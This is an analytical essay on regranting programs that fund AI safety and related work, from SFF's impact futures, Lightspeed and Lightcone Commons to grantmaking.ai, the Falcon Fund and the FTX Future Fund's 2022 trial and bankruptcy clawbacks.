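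Impact futures enlarge the budgets of Speculators who fund what the evaluators like and shrink the budgets of those who fund what the evaluators reject. This makes sense if the evaluators are usually right, since money spent on a poor project is wasted. But if a Speculator has seen something the evaluators missed, the rule penalizes the independent judgment that justifies giving individuals a budget.

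The rule also gives Speculators little credit for finding unknown groups. Suppose a Speculator finds one and lets it into the round with $10,000, and the evaluators then recommend $336,000 for it. The impact future covers only the first $10,000, so at a ratio of 3 it settles at no more than $30,000. Another Speculator can earn just as much by giving $10,000 to a famous organization that any of the 40 Speculators would have let in. The Survival and Flourishing Fund could correct this by giving the first Speculator to back an applicant a share of the credit for everything the round later recommends for that applicant.

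### Pay and top-ups in other programs

The Future Fund did something similar in 2022 by tying part of a regrantor's pay to its later support for projects the regrantor had seeded. A regrantor who gave a promising researcher $50,000 could earn more if the fund later gave that researcher a much larger grant. The fund shut down nine months after announcing the program, so there was little time to see whether this rule worked.

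Pay can motivate people whom a larger budget would not. Regranting takes time, and someone with a full-time job may not want the extra work of giving away another $200,000. But the rule also rewarded volume, which gave regrantors a personal reason to approve a doubtful grant when no better one was available.

Manifund instead relies on top-ups from its staff and donors. Becker gave away about seven times as much in the 2025 cycle as he did from his 2023 budget, which shows how much a budget can grow when the host and its donors keep trusting a regrantor.

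| Program | Reward | Who decides | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speculation Grants | Larger or smaller budget | Evaluators and Tallinn | Formula applied after the next round |
| Future Fund, 2022 | Pay | The fund | Volume, quality and its own later support |
| Manifund | Larger budget | Staff and donors | Their judgment of past grants |

Top-ups are more flexible than a formula, because a donor can wait two years to see what a grant achieved, or forgive nine failures for one great success. But a donor can also be swayed by an entertaining explanation or a well-known name, and a regrantor who backs a project too sensitive to describe will find it harder to attract money. Becker's public account of his mistakes is useful to other regrantors, but a less secure regrantor might hesitate to publish one while hoping for a top-up.

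The 2% fee for evaluators on Lightcone Commons rewards volume directly, but it rewards quality only to the extent that funders notice it and follow better evaluators more closely.

### Rewarded for predicting the judges

None of these programs can observe how much good a grant did, so they reward regrantors when an evaluator, staff member or donor later judges their grants favorably. A regrantor who wants a larger budget therefore has reason to consider what that person will like.

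Suppose Alice can give $50,000 to one of two projects. She is 90% sure that evaluators will value the first at $33,000. She thinks the second is twice as good, but sees only a 20% chance that evaluators will recognize this and value it at the full $50,000. At a ratio of 3, the first grant would add about $89,000 to her future budget on average, and the second would add $30,000. Choosing the project she thinks is better would therefore cost her nearly $60,000 of future budget.

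This drawback would be acceptable if the evaluators had better information than Alice, but they usually see the project only a few months after she does. It has not had time to produce much, so they judge its promise, as she did. The fund changes its evaluators from one round to the next, and Zach pointed out that nobody is responsible for following an applicant from year to year. An evaluator in 2027 might learn that a 2025 grant had been a great success, but by then the Speculator's budget would already have changed.

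Evaluators also have little time for each project. Each had to skim all 200 or so proposals in the 2026 round but form opinions on only 50. Twelve evaluators doing the minimum would produce 600 opinions, an average of three per proposal, and famous applicants probably get more than that. A low settlement for an obscure project may mean only that few evaluators looked at it closely.

Even a well-informed evaluator can draw the wrong curve. Zach described an experienced colleague whose curves at first implied that no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7 million. The colleague changed some of them after Zach objected. Another participant, who thought the description might refer to them, replied that the limit made more sense in context, though they agreed with the post overall. Zach thought most errors were harder to spot than this one. These are two people's impressions of one round,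 and Zach still rated the funding decisions "moderately good". But the impact futures are calculated from the same curves, so an error that gives a project too little money also gives its Speculator too small a budget.

Speculators and evaluators are often the same people. Nine of the twelve evaluators in 2025 agreed to be named, and five of those nine were also on the public list of Speculators: Mowshowitz, Nate Soares, Irene Solaiman, Nell Watson and Bálint Gyevnár. Removing Soares's valuations when the fund settles his grants stops him from rewarding himself, but the remaining evaluators may still favor his grants if they share his assumptions, have read his arguments or know that he will be judging their grants too. In those cases, agreement between the two groups, such as the 75 endorsements in 2025, is weaker evidence of good judgment than it appears.

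The S-Process reduces this danger because it does not require a consensus. A Speculator with unusual views can still do well if one influential evaluator agrees, and evaluators can differ sharply, as the money from the freedom and fairness tracks shows. The danger is greater for projects that no evaluator in a given round understands. Adding evaluators from other fields would help these projects. So would reviewing a random sample of Speculation Grants two or three years later and adjusting budgets again.

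A commenter on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's forum post raised a different objection, about grants that might do serious harm. If an impact future cannot fall below zero, a Speculator loses no more from a disastrous grant than from a useless one. Suppose ten Speculators each make one $50,000 grant, and Tallinn adds $1 million to their budgets. Nine of the projects are ordinary. There is a 10% chance that the evaluators value the tenth at 100 times any of the others, and a 90% chance that they consider it harmful and give it nothing.

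If the gamble succeeds, the tenth Speculator receives about $917,000 and the other nine about $9,000 each, so the nine lose most of what they spent. The average settlement for the gamble is therefore about $92,000, nearly twice its cost, even if the gamble would do more harm than good overall. The commenter added that the reward is greatest when nobody else would fund the project, which makes the unilateralist's curse worse.

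These numbers are extreme, and a Speculator can refuse a harmful grant whatever the formula pays. The fund treats Speculators' decisions as suggestions, so it can also decline to make a grant. A penalty for harm would still be useful because it would make Speculators consider bad outcomes before staff have to. The fund could subtract more than the cost of the grant from a Speculator's budget when evaluators agree that a project has done damage. It would have to set a high standard for this, or Speculators would avoid anything controversial.

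### A recommendation the fund withdrew

In October 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew its recommendation for John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, after it had paid a Speculation Grant. In the 2025 round, the fund had recommended $258,000 for his research, including a Speculation Grant of $200,000.

The fund said it objected to Wentworth's public statements, so the withdrawal is not evidence that his Speculator misjudged the research. Impact futures depend on how much evaluators value a project, and the published rules don't cover a recommendation that the fund later withdraws for another reason. If the fund followed its formula, the Speculator's budget could grow because of a grant the fund no longer wanted to support. If it set the settlement to zero, Speculators would have to predict how the fund would react to a grantee's public statements as well as what evaluators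 would think of the work.

The case shows why grantees benefit from being paid early. An organization can normally keep a Speculation Grant once it has received it, but a recommendation in the full round can change before the money arrives.

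## Lightspeed Grants and later fast rounds

Lightspeed Grants tried to combine the speed of a Speculation Grant with the scrutiny of an S-Process round. Oliver Habryka, who had made grants for both the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, opened it in June 2023 through his organization, Lightcone Infrastructure. Jaan Tallinn was the main funder. Three more fast programs followed in 2026. Habryka launched Lightcone Commons, and a Manifund regrantor started the Falcon Fund. A team working with Manifund also ran a round of small grants on grantmaking.ai.

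| Program | Who judges | Stated time to a decision | Regranting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightspeed venture grants, 2023 | One Speculator | 14 days | Yes |
| Lightspeed round, 2023 | About five evaluators | 30 to 60 days | No |
| Lightcone Commons direct grants, 2026 | One direct grantor | 1 to 2 weeks, as a goal | Yes |
| Lightcone Commons first round, 2026 | 15 evaluators | 2 months after the deadline | No |
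| grantmaking.ai round, 2026 | Three reviewers | 15 days after the priority deadline | Only a small part |
| Falcon Fund, 2026 | One regrantor | Under a week | Yes |

### One application, two routes

Habryka thought existing funders made applications needlessly complicated and then took months to answer, often with no word in between. This made small experiments slow, and someone who waits months for money to test an idea, then months more for money to continue it, can try very few ideas.

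Lightspeed planned to give away $5 million and accepted requests from $5,000 to $5 million. Habryka expected an application to take one to two hours, and held weekly video sessions for people likely to procrastinate or overthink it. Applicants needed only a very rough budget, but individuals who would live on the grant had to include their taxes. When a reader pointed out that working out the taxes could take longer than the rest of the form, Habryka told people in that position to apply anyway. Individuals seeking a Speculation Grant had to find a fiscal sponsor first, but Lightspeed arranged one for successful applicants who needed it.

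The main route was an S-Process round with about five evaluators. Funders could read the evaluators' reasoning before deciding how much to give, and could withdraw. None of these evaluators served in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's previous or next round, so a project that one group disliked could get a fresh evaluation from the other. Like other S-Process rounds, this one was not regranting.

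Lightspeed's venture grants were a form of regranting. An applicant who needed a quick answer could tick a box and explain why, and a Speculator could then pay for the project at once from an existing Speculation Grants budget. Lightspeed would later adjust the Speculator's budget, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund does. Using the existing Speculators let Habryka start sooner, but he intended to recruit separate venture grantors for the second round.

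Applicants could request a venture grant and still stay in the round, and more than 200 did. Habryka had asked people to request one only if a fast answer would help them substantially, because the Speculators could consider only a limited number of requests. He was fairly confident of answering within 14 days, but warned that this might mean rejecting a lot of people. Rejected applicants who had chosen both routes then had to wait for the round, and could learn very little about their chances from the fast rejection.

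### What arrived on time

Applications closed on 6 July, and Lightspeed had promised decisions around the start of August. On 29 July it emailed the applicants who had chosen both routes to say that venture granting was over and that final decisions would probably come on 14 August, with the money following by the end of that month. On that schedule, people who applied when the round opened would wait about ten weeks for a decision, longer than Lightspeed's 60-day limit, while those who applied on the last day would wait less than six weeks.

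At least one applicant, who had proposed monitoring wastewater in Nigeria, waited much longer. Several months later he wrote publicly that he still did not know whether Lightspeed had accepted his proposal. Habryka checked the records and found that an email sent on 8 August had bounced without anyone noticing. Some answers had apparently gone out before the predicted date.

JJ Hepburn later wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that he remembered the decisions taking much longer than expected but still being "pretty quick overall". He thought Lightspeed handled the delay very well, and much better than the Long-Term Future Fund handled its own. He judged funders more by how late they were than by the total wait, because not knowing when an answer will come is what hurts applicants. He also thought the S-Process was a strange choice for a fast program, since one missing input can hold up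 the whole calculation, and that the program's name raised expectations too high. A member of the LessWrong team had made a similar complaint about the name at the launch, suggesting "Quite Fast Grants" for anything that took longer than about a day.

Habryka replied that Hepburn had misunderstood the design, because the speed came from the venture grants. He said that every venture grant applicant heard back within two weeks, and that the round's decisions came at the deadline or perhaps a week or two later. Both men were writing from memory, and they hardly disagree about the round. Habryka's claim about the venture grants is harder to assess. The email of 29 July went out 23 days after applications closed, which suggests that some applicants may still have been waiting, though it could have been a second notice to people who already had an answer.

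Habryka put the amount distributed at about $10 million, twice the original budget. Some of the money arrived after Lightspeed had sent out decisions, so Lightspeed reversed some rejections. Applicants who had taken another job in the meantime might have found it hard to accept a late grant. Lightspeed does not appear to have published a full list of its grants, so outsiders cannot check the total or see how much of it Speculators gave through venture grants.

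### Why there was no second round

Lightspeed paid its five evaluators $20,000 each. Habryka estimated that the round also took about eight months of his organization's staff time. Much of that was his own time, which he valued at about $700,000 a year, though he drew no salary. He thought continuing would require roughly $500,000 a year. That is 10% of the $5 million Lightspeed had planned to give away, or 5% of the $10 million he said it gave away. Manifund also asks donors to add 5% for its costs.

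Nobody covered this cost. Habryka said that Open Philanthropy had refused to fund any of his organization's work except LessWrong, and that it stopped supporting LessWrong soon afterwards. He found it ironic that so little money was available for work that helped funders coordinate. FTX was also suing Lightcone, which he said did not fit well with distributing millions of dollars. He was still interested in running another round but doubted that he could sustain it.

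This explanation comes from one person, who was seeking the money, and Open Philanthropy may have had other reasons for its decision. But the episode shows that donors can be willing to double a round's grants while nobody pays to run the next round. A fee on each grant solves this problem because the fee income grows with the amount given away.

### Lightcone Commons and its direct grantors

Habryka introduced such a fee in *Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026) in July 2026. It adds 5% to each grant, with 3% going to the platform and 2% to the evaluator who recommended the grant. At 3%, a platform that moves about $17 million a year earns the $500,000 he had wanted for Lightspeed. Large funders pay less, and he waived the fees on the Long-Term Future Fund's contribution.

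He expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million. Tallinn offered $10 million if other funders matched it, and Dustin Moskovitz, one of the two main donors behind Coefficient Giving, planned to give about $5 million. By 1 November, according to Manifund, the expected total had reached about $45 million, and 15 evaluators had joined, including Zvi Mowshowitz, Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer Scott Alexander and Richard Ngo, a former policy researcher at OpenAI.

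Habryka calls the platform's regrantors "direct grantors". A funder can give a budget to anyone and choose how much of a veto to keep over their grants. It can review each grant itself, ask Lightcone's staff to go through a short checklist, or let grants go out as soon as possible.

If the next round supports a project that a grantor has already funded directly, it repays the grantor first. For example, if a grantor with $100,000 gives a project $10,000, the first $10,000 that the round allocates to that project goes back to the grantor's budget instead of to the project.

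| Round allocates to the project | Project receives in total | Grantor's budget afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| $4,000 | $10,000 | $94,000 |
| $0 | $10,000 | $90,000 |

The researcher can start work immediately, and the direct grantor bears the cost if the round's evaluators reject the project.

The automatic repayment never exceeds what the grantor spent, so it lacks the very large potential payout of an impact future, but it also gives no extra reward for finding an excellent unknown project. Habryka encourages funders to correct this by increasing the budgets of people whose grants turn out to be highly valuable, and by partly repaying grants that almost succeeded in the round. How well this works will depend on whether busy funders make these adjustments.

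Habryka said that direct grants would be limited in the first round. In later rounds, he wants most successful applicants to receive at least part of their money within one or two weeks of applying. If that happens, one person will usually decide on the first payment, and the evaluators will mostly decide how much more to add and whom to repay.

### How the first round kept to its timetable

Applications closed on 23 August 2026, and Habryka planned to announce the recommendations by about 23 October. The site still had no results on 1 November, but one applicant, the forecasting company Manifold Markets, announced that day that the platform's funders had decided to give it $275,000. By mid-November, Lightcone Commons had announced that all first-round grants were decided and had published a report on them. The public results were therefore one to three weeks late, a delay similar to Lightspeed's.

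Habryka told applicants that they should receive money within a month of decisions being announced, but funders commit only to sending it within two months. A funder who misses that deadline cannot take part again, and Lightcone would try to find another funder for the affected projects.

A commenter on the launch post calculated that with quarterly rounds and a two-month review, applicants would wait two to five months, longer than at several other large funders. Habryka answered that only the first round needed such an early deadline. He expected the wait to average about two months at first, and two to three weeks once he could hold a round every month. He said he would be surprised if Lightcone Commons did not become the fastest funder of its size by a wide margin.

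His plans for the second round suggest that he is serious about this. He originally promised results around 23 January 2027, but the site later listed mid-December as the end of the round. Applications would close three weeks before that, and evaluators' recommendations were due on 1 December. Someone who applied at the last minute could hear back within a month, but evaluators would have only about a week to consider that application, compared with up to two months in the first round.

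### What the evaluators no longer have to read

Lightcone Commons saves evaluators time by requiring less reading. They can keep to subjects they know instead of skimming every application, as evaluators for the Survival and Flourishing Fund must. They also don't have to attend meetings, though Habryka expects funders to trust evaluators less if they never discuss their recommendations.

He estimates that a new evaluator needs at least 40 to 50 hours of preparation and another 20 to 30 hours each round. At the full 2% fee, a $45 million round would pay the 15 evaluators an average of $60,000 each, three times what Lightspeed paid. Discounts make the real average lower, and pay will be uneven because the fees go to the evaluators funders trust most.

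Applications no longer need a Speculator's approval to enter the round, and Lightcone Commons' *Apply* says funders, evaluators and direct grantors can see them by default. Staff read each application as it arrives and add several ratings of one to five stars, subject tags and a score estimating whether AI wrote the text. One reader asked whether staff would in practice judge projects before the evaluators did. This seems likely to some extent, because evaluators who do not have to read everything will be tempted to start with the highest-rated applications. A strange project that staff rate poorly may then never be read seriously, even though nobody formally rejected it.

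Neither evaluators nor funders can block a grant that somebody else wants to make. Habryka wants people who strongly disagree to be able to split the cost of projects they all like. He can refuse to send a payment through his own organization, but the funder can still pay the project directly. The lack of a veto helps unusual projects, but the unilateralist's curse applies here too. Evaluators can criticize one another's reasoning before the money goes out, but only the funder decides whether to act on the criticism.

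Mowshowitz, writing on thezvi, worried instead that taking part could damage the "epistemic environment" in which he and other evaluators form their views. He was reassured that his work for the Survival and Flourishing Fund had not done so. He thought the fund was unusually good at shutting out people who tried to game its process, and that Lightcone Commons would need to be equally firm.

### A million dollars in small grants

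Even with a large platform, applicants still fill in many similar forms. *We're building grantmaking.ai* describes people answering slightly different versions of the same questions for five funders, while donors cannot tell whether a project already has enough money or "desperately needs $30K to survive another quarter". Grantmaking.ai was meant to collect this information in one public place. Its founders were most interested in small projects that large funders pass over.

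They opened with a $1 million round in summer 2026, funded by Anton Makiievskyi, who had assembled the team. Grants ranged from $5,000 to $50,000. The first reviewers, Ryan Kidd, Gavin Leech and Marcus Abramovitch, were all Manifund regrantors, and Manifund handled the payments. Anyone who applied by 13 July was guaranteed priority review, and the organizers aimed to make every decision by 28 July.

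The round used regrantors as reviewers, but its published terms did not give any of the three a budget or the power to approve a grant alone, so it was not a regranting program. However, *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai* also announced $100,000 in regranting budgets for the best commenters. This was a new way to choose regrantors, because the organizers could judge people by how well they assessed real applications instead of by reputation or past grants. An unknown person with good judgment could earn a budget this way, at little risk to the donor.

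The round closed in July. According to Manifund, the full $1 million went to 33 of the 581 applications, an average of $30,303 each. If commenters did receive budgets, the projects they chose must be among those 33.

The organizers screened out 143 applications, and reviewers endorsed 91. If all funded projects came from the endorsed group, almost two thirds of the endorsed projects received nothing. At the same average grant size, funding all 91 would have cost about $2.8 million. Before the deadline, someone answering questions about the round had written that money seemed plentiful and great applicants scarce. The results suggest the opposite, at least for small grants, unless reviewers endorsed many projects they considered merely acceptable.

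Two weeks is a short time to review this many applications. Spending ten minutes on each of the 438 that passed the first screening would take 73 hours, or about 24 hours per reviewer if the three divided them up. Ten minutes is enough to notice an impressive record or a confused plan, but hardly enough to call references or check a technical claim. The organizers relied on public comments for some of the information the reviewers lacked time to gather.

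One reader warned that reviewers might give too much weight to the first few comments or to well-known names, and suggested that reviewers write down their views privately before seeing the discussion. The organizers had considered hiding reviewers' scores from one another but decided against it for the first round. Independent scores would have been especially useful because the three reviewers already knew one another's work as regrantors.

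The round did make later evaluation easier. According to Manifund's *grantmaking.ai* (2026), every grantee agreed to post brief public progress reports each quarter and to tell the organizers about other funding received while the round was open. If grantees post the reports, donors will be able to see which small projects made progress without asking each one. Some unsuccessful applications may also have had a second chance, because Lightcone Commons imported recent ones from grantmaking.ai, Manifund and the Long-Term Future Fund.

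The organizers published a retrospective on 14 August. They had "many ideas for the future" but needed time to settle their plans. By the start of November, they had kept the site running but had not announced a second round or a fee to pay for one. Habryka's new platform did have an announced fee.

### One person, one week

The Falcon Fund has no evaluators. Manifund launched it in April 2026 under Abramovitch, a professional trader and poker player who had been regranting for AI safety since 2023. It is an animal welfare fund with a particular focus on how advanced AI will affect animals, so only part of its work involves AI, and little of it is AI safety in the usual sense. It is still a simple form of regranting, with one pool of money and one unpaid regrantor.

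Abramovitch aims to decide in less than a week on grants of $25,000 to $150,000, and Manifund says it can send the money within three days of his decision. A commenter who welcomed the fund said projects in the area often waited three to twelve months for a decision. Abramovitch also planned to approach promising people himself instead of mainly waiting for applications. Manifund publishes his reasons and charges a 5% fee, as it does for its other grants.

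Manifund hoped to raise $2 million by mid-May. By 29 September, about five months after the launch, the fund had made five grants worth $140,000. The average grant of $28,000 was close to the bottom of Abramovitch's stated range. He then renewed his call for proposals, offering $500,000. A fast decision helps only once there is a suitable project and money to fund it, and a single regrantor has to find the projects while also doing everything else.

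With no second evaluator, donors are mainly judging Abramovitch, so the accuracy of his record matters a great deal. According to Manifund's announcement, he nudged a friend to start Mechanize, a company that makes training environments for AI models, and offered its first investment. One reader objected to counting this as a success for AI safety, because Mechanize wanted to build AI that would replace human labor and denied that misaligned AI was a serious danger.

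Abramovitch then corrected the story. He said that his friend had already been starting the company, and that his own investment had replaced part of another investor's, since the founders had no trouble raising money. He would have left the example out, but Chen had wanted to include it. Chen took responsibility for any errors and said that Abramovitch had mainly influenced the founders by persuading them not to structure the company as a nonprofit. Donors learned from this that the regrantor was more careful about his own counterfactual impact than the host raising money on his behalf.

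## The Future Fund's 2022 trial and its collapse

The FTX Future Fund gave its regrantors far more money to grant than any AI safety program has since. By mid-June 2022, the regrantors had made 168 grants and investments worth about $31 million, roughly six times what Manifund's regrantors gave away in the three years to July 2026. Most of what outsiders know about the trial comes from an update that the fund's staff published that summer, less than halfway through the trial and before FTX collapsed in November.

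### A test with $100 million

When it launched in February 2022, the Future Fund planned to give away at least $100 million that year and thought it could give up to $1 billion. It set out to test which ways of giving would still work at that scale and expand the ones that succeeded. If regranting and other decentralized methods failed, it would probably take more initiative itself.

Regranting, leopold and Beckstead hoped, would find grants the fund would have missed, help new people start projects, and reveal who could become a strong grantmaker. The trial had more than $100 million for the six months to the end of September. That spring the fund also ran its open call for applications, and its staff made grants of their own. Beckstead and colleagues reported on all three in June.

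| | Regranting | Open call | Staff's own grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants and investments | 168 | 69 | 25 |
| Total | $31 million | $27 million | $73 million |
| Average | $185,000 | $390,000 | $2.9 million |
| Under $50,000 | 110 | 6 | 3 |
| $50,000 to $500,000 | 47 | 49 | 6 |
| $500,000 or more | 11 | 14 | 16 |
| For AI | 60 ($11 million) | 15 ($5 million) | 1 ($5 million) |

Regrantors made almost two thirds of the fund's grants with less than a quarter of its money. They played a larger role in AI, where they made 60 of the 76 grants and supplied over half the money. In biosecurity the open call funded more, with $12 million going to 16 projects, compared with $1 million from regrantors to 11 projects. Because the two methods found different projects, it is hard to say which is the better way to find them.

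Regrantors had used less than a third of the money after about 40% of the time. More than half of them had made no grants, so the others had made about three or more each. The fund refilled the budgets of some who had spent everything. More regrantors would probably have made a grant by the end of September, because ten weeks is not long to find a project worth $100,000 and an expiring budget encourages people to give late.

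### A few large grants and many small ones

The 110 smallest regrants averaged $18,000, while the 11 largest accounted for about three quarters of the total, so judging the program by its typical grant would miss where most of the money went.

Many of the small grants went to people at the start of their careers. More than 20 grants of $3,000 to $20,000 each paid for university students to do summer research, mostly in AI safety. Thomas Kwa received $37,500 for AI safety research, and Andi Peng received $42,600 for her salary and computing costs while she worked on alignment. One middle-sized grant provided up to $490,000 for a nine-week summer course on machine learning and safety for as many as 100 students, or about $4,900 a student. Another gave AI Impacts, a research group, up to $250,000 to repeat a 2016 survey that asked AI researchers when machines would outperform people.

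The largest regrant was $5 million to Ought, an organization building a research assistant called Elicit on top of a language model. The fund supported Ought for its work on "process-based systems", in which people supervise the steps an AI system takes instead of judging only its final answer. Beckstead and colleagues thought this could help people supervise AI on a larger scale and so reduce the risk from misaligned systems. The grant accounted for about a sixth of all the regranted money and nearly half of the regranted money for AI. Without it, the average AI regrant would have been around $100,000.

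The usual argument for regranting is that a part-time regrantor knows people a foundation has never heard of. That fits the student grants much better than it fits Elicit, since staff who had placed $73 million in 25 grants could have investigated a $5 million proposal themselves. The argument is also doubtful for the regrantors' $1 million investment in the forecasting company Manifold Markets. Beckstead and colleagues listed the company among the new and interesting proposals that had reached them through the open call, so the fund would have known about it without any regrantor.

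Their update described five of the 11 largest regrants. The other six must have totaled about $13.5 million, more than two fifths of everything the regrantors had given.

### What the fund thought it had learned

Regranting was the method Beckstead and colleagues were "currently most excited about". They thought the program had done better than they had expected at finding unfamiliar projects and at avoiding waste, harmful grants and quarrels among the people involved. They saw promising signs that it had launched good new projects and brought capable people into the field, but thought it was too early to tell. The projects' founders looked impressive based on their earlier work, but few had yet done much of the work the fund was paying for.

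Some regrantors said the role had changed how they behaved. One thought the most valuable part was that they had started encouraging people to begin projects, even when another funder was a better fit. A table of grants would not show these changes. However, the fund chose which comments to publish, and a regrantor hoping for a bigger budget had little reason to complain.

According to the update, a majority of the regrants were opportunities the fund would not have known about by default. This majority is by number of grants, so 85 would be enough. If all 85 were small grants, at the average size for small grants, they would total $1.5 million, or 5% of the money. The claim is easy to believe for small grants, such as $5,000 for a student's summer, but it could be true even if the fund already knew about every large project.

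To gauge waste, Beckstead and colleagues estimated that they would probably have made about 80% of the regrants on their own judgment, measured by dollars rather than by number of grants. Because a few large grants dominate that share, the staff could have doubted 153 of the 168 grants, or only the grant to Elicit and one $1 million grant.

A regrantor can be useful by finding a project the staff do not know about, by recognizing merit in it that they would miss, or both.

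| | Staff would have liked it anyway | Staff approved it mainly out of deference |
|---|---|---|
| Staff would have heard of it | The regrantor adds little except perhaps speed | The regrantor adds judgment |
| Staff would not have heard of it | The regrantor finds the project | The regrantor finds the project and adds judgment |

The 80% figure would be the same whether most grants belonged in the top left box, making the program a roundabout way for the fund to do its own work, or in the bottom left, making it an excellent way to find projects. To distinguish these cases, the fund would have needed to mark each regrant on both questions and report the answers by number and by dollars. If the staff's judgment was good, the 80% figure is some reassurance about waste, but it provides very little evidence of how much the regrantors added.

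The staff saw few harmful proposals, but this is also limited evidence. Most regrantors were inactive, so the trial tested only the keener ones over a short period, and the staff could count only the harms they recognized.

### Time saved, and whose

The fund compared regranting with its open call, which drew about 1,700 applications. First reviewers gave about 20% of them at least 6 points out of 10, and the fund supported 18% of those, or about 61 projects. It funded only around 8 of the roughly 1,360 others, so a low first score almost always meant rejection. Staff spent much of their time arguing over borderline cases, and the open call took them about twice as long as they had hoped.

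The trial was also an imperfect test of open calls. Minh Nguyen, a reader with connections to effective altruism who followed FTX's founder on Twitter, first heard of the fund in mid-April, weeks after the deadline.

Regranting took less than half as much staff time per dollar as the open call, partly because some regrants were large. Reading a $5 million proposal does not take 500 times as long as reading one for $10,000. If regranting had taken exactly half as much time per dollar and staff had spent the same time on every regrant, the 157 regrants below $500,000 would have taken more staff time per dollar than the open call. In practice, much of the time went into designing the program, a one-time task, so the fund expected staff time per dollar to fall.

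Staff time doesn't include the time spent by applicants or regrantors. Owen Cotton-Barratt, commenting on the update, pointed out that an open call probably takes much more of applicants' time than regranting does. If each application took five hours, an invented but modest figure, the unsuccessful applicants spent more than 8,000 hours in total. Regranting avoids most of this waste, though partly by never giving strangers the chance to apply.

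The fund cited Braden Leach, the law student whose grant it approved within 24 hours, as its example of why speed matters. His grant, which paid for research and writing at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, was the largest of more than 30 for training and career changes. The smallest was $1,450. The example is convincing, because a funder that took three months would very likely have lost him to the law firm. But Beckstead and colleagues did not estimate how many of the other 167 grants depended on a quick answer. A student planning a summer project, for instance, might have been able to wait two or three weeks.

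### November 2022

The fund's staff resigned on 10 November (Reynolds, 2022, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*), and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. In their resignation post, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that they could no longer process grants and had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the business that funded them. They expected the fund to be unable to honor many of its committed grants. They gave grantees an email address and offered to answer questions in a personal capacity.

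The harm to a grantee depended on when the money was due. Someone still waiting for a first payment might already have left a job or turned one down. Someone who had been paid in full could be asked to return the money, because US bankruptcy law lets the estate, which manages a failed company's assets for its creditors, reclaim some of the payments the company made before it failed. A charity or researcher may have to repay a grant even if they accepted it in good faith and have already spent it. A researcher who had spent half of a $40,000 grant could therefore face a claim for the full $40,000 with $20,000 left in the bank.

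The estate had reason to pursue donations in particular. FTX had promised its foundation at least 1% of its fee revenue, but according to the *FTX Examiners Initial Report* (2024), written by an examiner the bankruptcy court appointed, the foundation's grants came from various bank accounts, several of which mixed customers' money with the company's.

The estate's lawyers listed over 1,200 donations and contacted more than 300 nonprofits, which had together received over $200 million. These figures cover all of FTX's giving, including the Future Fund's. The lawyers began with the largest recipients, and by March 2024 they had collected about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without going to court.

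They also concluded that recovering the smallest donations would cost more than it brought in. Two thirds of the regrants had been for less than $50,000, so this should have reassured most recipients. But Molly wrote in *FTX Examiner Report*, prepared for Open Philanthropy's legal team, that she knew of many grantees below that amount who had already received letters demanding the money. She could not tell what amount the lawyers considered too small to pursue, and suggested that people who had hired a bankruptcy attorney tell the attorney about the finding.

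Larger organizations were less likely to escape notice. *FTX Strikes Deal To Recoup $22.5M In Charitable Donations* (Cameron, 2023) reported that FTX had asked the court to approve a settlement with the American half of Effective Ventures, a pair of linked charities that house effective altruist projects. According to Effective Ventures' *EV updates*, the British and American charities together paid $26,786,503, exactly what they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022.

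Lightcone Infrastructure could not do the same. Oliver Habryka said Lightcone had received about $4 million and spent or committed nearly all of it before FTX failed. It had run out of money by early 2023. He offered the estate a large share of what Lightcone owned, but the estate refused and later sued. When he tried to raise money to repay FTX's creditors, Open Philanthropy declined to contribute.

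### Help from other funders

Nonlinear, another organization in the field, announced emergency funding three days after the resignations, and a job-matching service for affected grantees followed on 21 November. Open Philanthropy made the most substantial offer in *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events*, which also links to posts about the other two.

Open Philanthropy invited applications from Future Fund grantees who had received only part of their money or none of it, and from those who had received it but wanted to set it aside for FTX's creditors or depositors. Applicants had to work on AI risk, biosecurity or building the part of the effective altruism community focused on the long-term future. Open Philanthropy did not guarantee funding and planned to judge applications by its usual standard.

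Open Philanthropy wrote in *Some comments on recent FTX-related events* that it needed to raise its bar for grants concerned with the long-term future but did not yet know how far, so it might cut support for a few projects or for many. The higher bar affected students whom regrantors had picked out in the spring, who now had to persuade the kind of large funder that regranting was meant to supplement. It also affected people who had never dealt with FTX.

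Open Philanthropy eventually recommended $753,162 to help individual Future Fund grantees with their career plans. This excludes its support for organizations, which it recorded separately. The sum is about 20 times the size of Thomas Kwa's grant.

### More than 100 regrantors and one source of money

None of this depended on who had chosen the grants, and an ordinary foundation with the same donors would have failed on the same day. Grantees chosen through the open call or by staff relied on the same money as the regrantors' grantees, and the staff had given away more than twice as much as the regrantors.

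Regranting spread the Future Fund's decisions among more than 100 people but did not diversify its funding. Sam Bankman-Fried, FTX's founder, provided most of the money, and Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh made major contributions. All four got their wealth from FTX and its sister trading firm, Alameda Research, so having four donors offered little more protection than having one.

Later programs have kept some of this weakness. One anonymous donor supplied most of Manifund's first round, and Jaan Tallinn finances the Speculation Grants. Even an honest donor would leave grantees without renewals if their investments lost value or they changed their mind. Lightcone Commons is less exposed because it draws on several funders with separate fortunes.

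A host can at least make sure it has the money before regrantors promise it to anyone. The Future Fund had "set aside" more than $100 million, but that money was evidently still exposed to FTX's failure. Manifund's donors, by contrast, give to a separate charity, and a regrantor's account opens with a deposit, so grantees can still receive what is in the account if the donor later goes bankrupt. This arrangement offers little protection against a donor's fraud, however, because the bankruptcy estate can try to reclaim a completed donation.

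The fund's staff had checked regrants for the risk of bad publicity, legal trouble and harm to the effective altruism community. FTX then caused all three, on a far larger scale than any $20,000 grant could have. The staff's checks would not have caught this risk because they covered outgoing grants, not the fund's own backer.

Grantees could do little to limit their exposure to FTX. Someone from Lightcone wrote in a comment on the resignation post that they had accepted FTX's grants despite distrusting Bankman-Fried, but went to a different funder for a loan to buy property, partly to avoid being tied to FTX for a long time. Lightcone still ended up in court over the grants.

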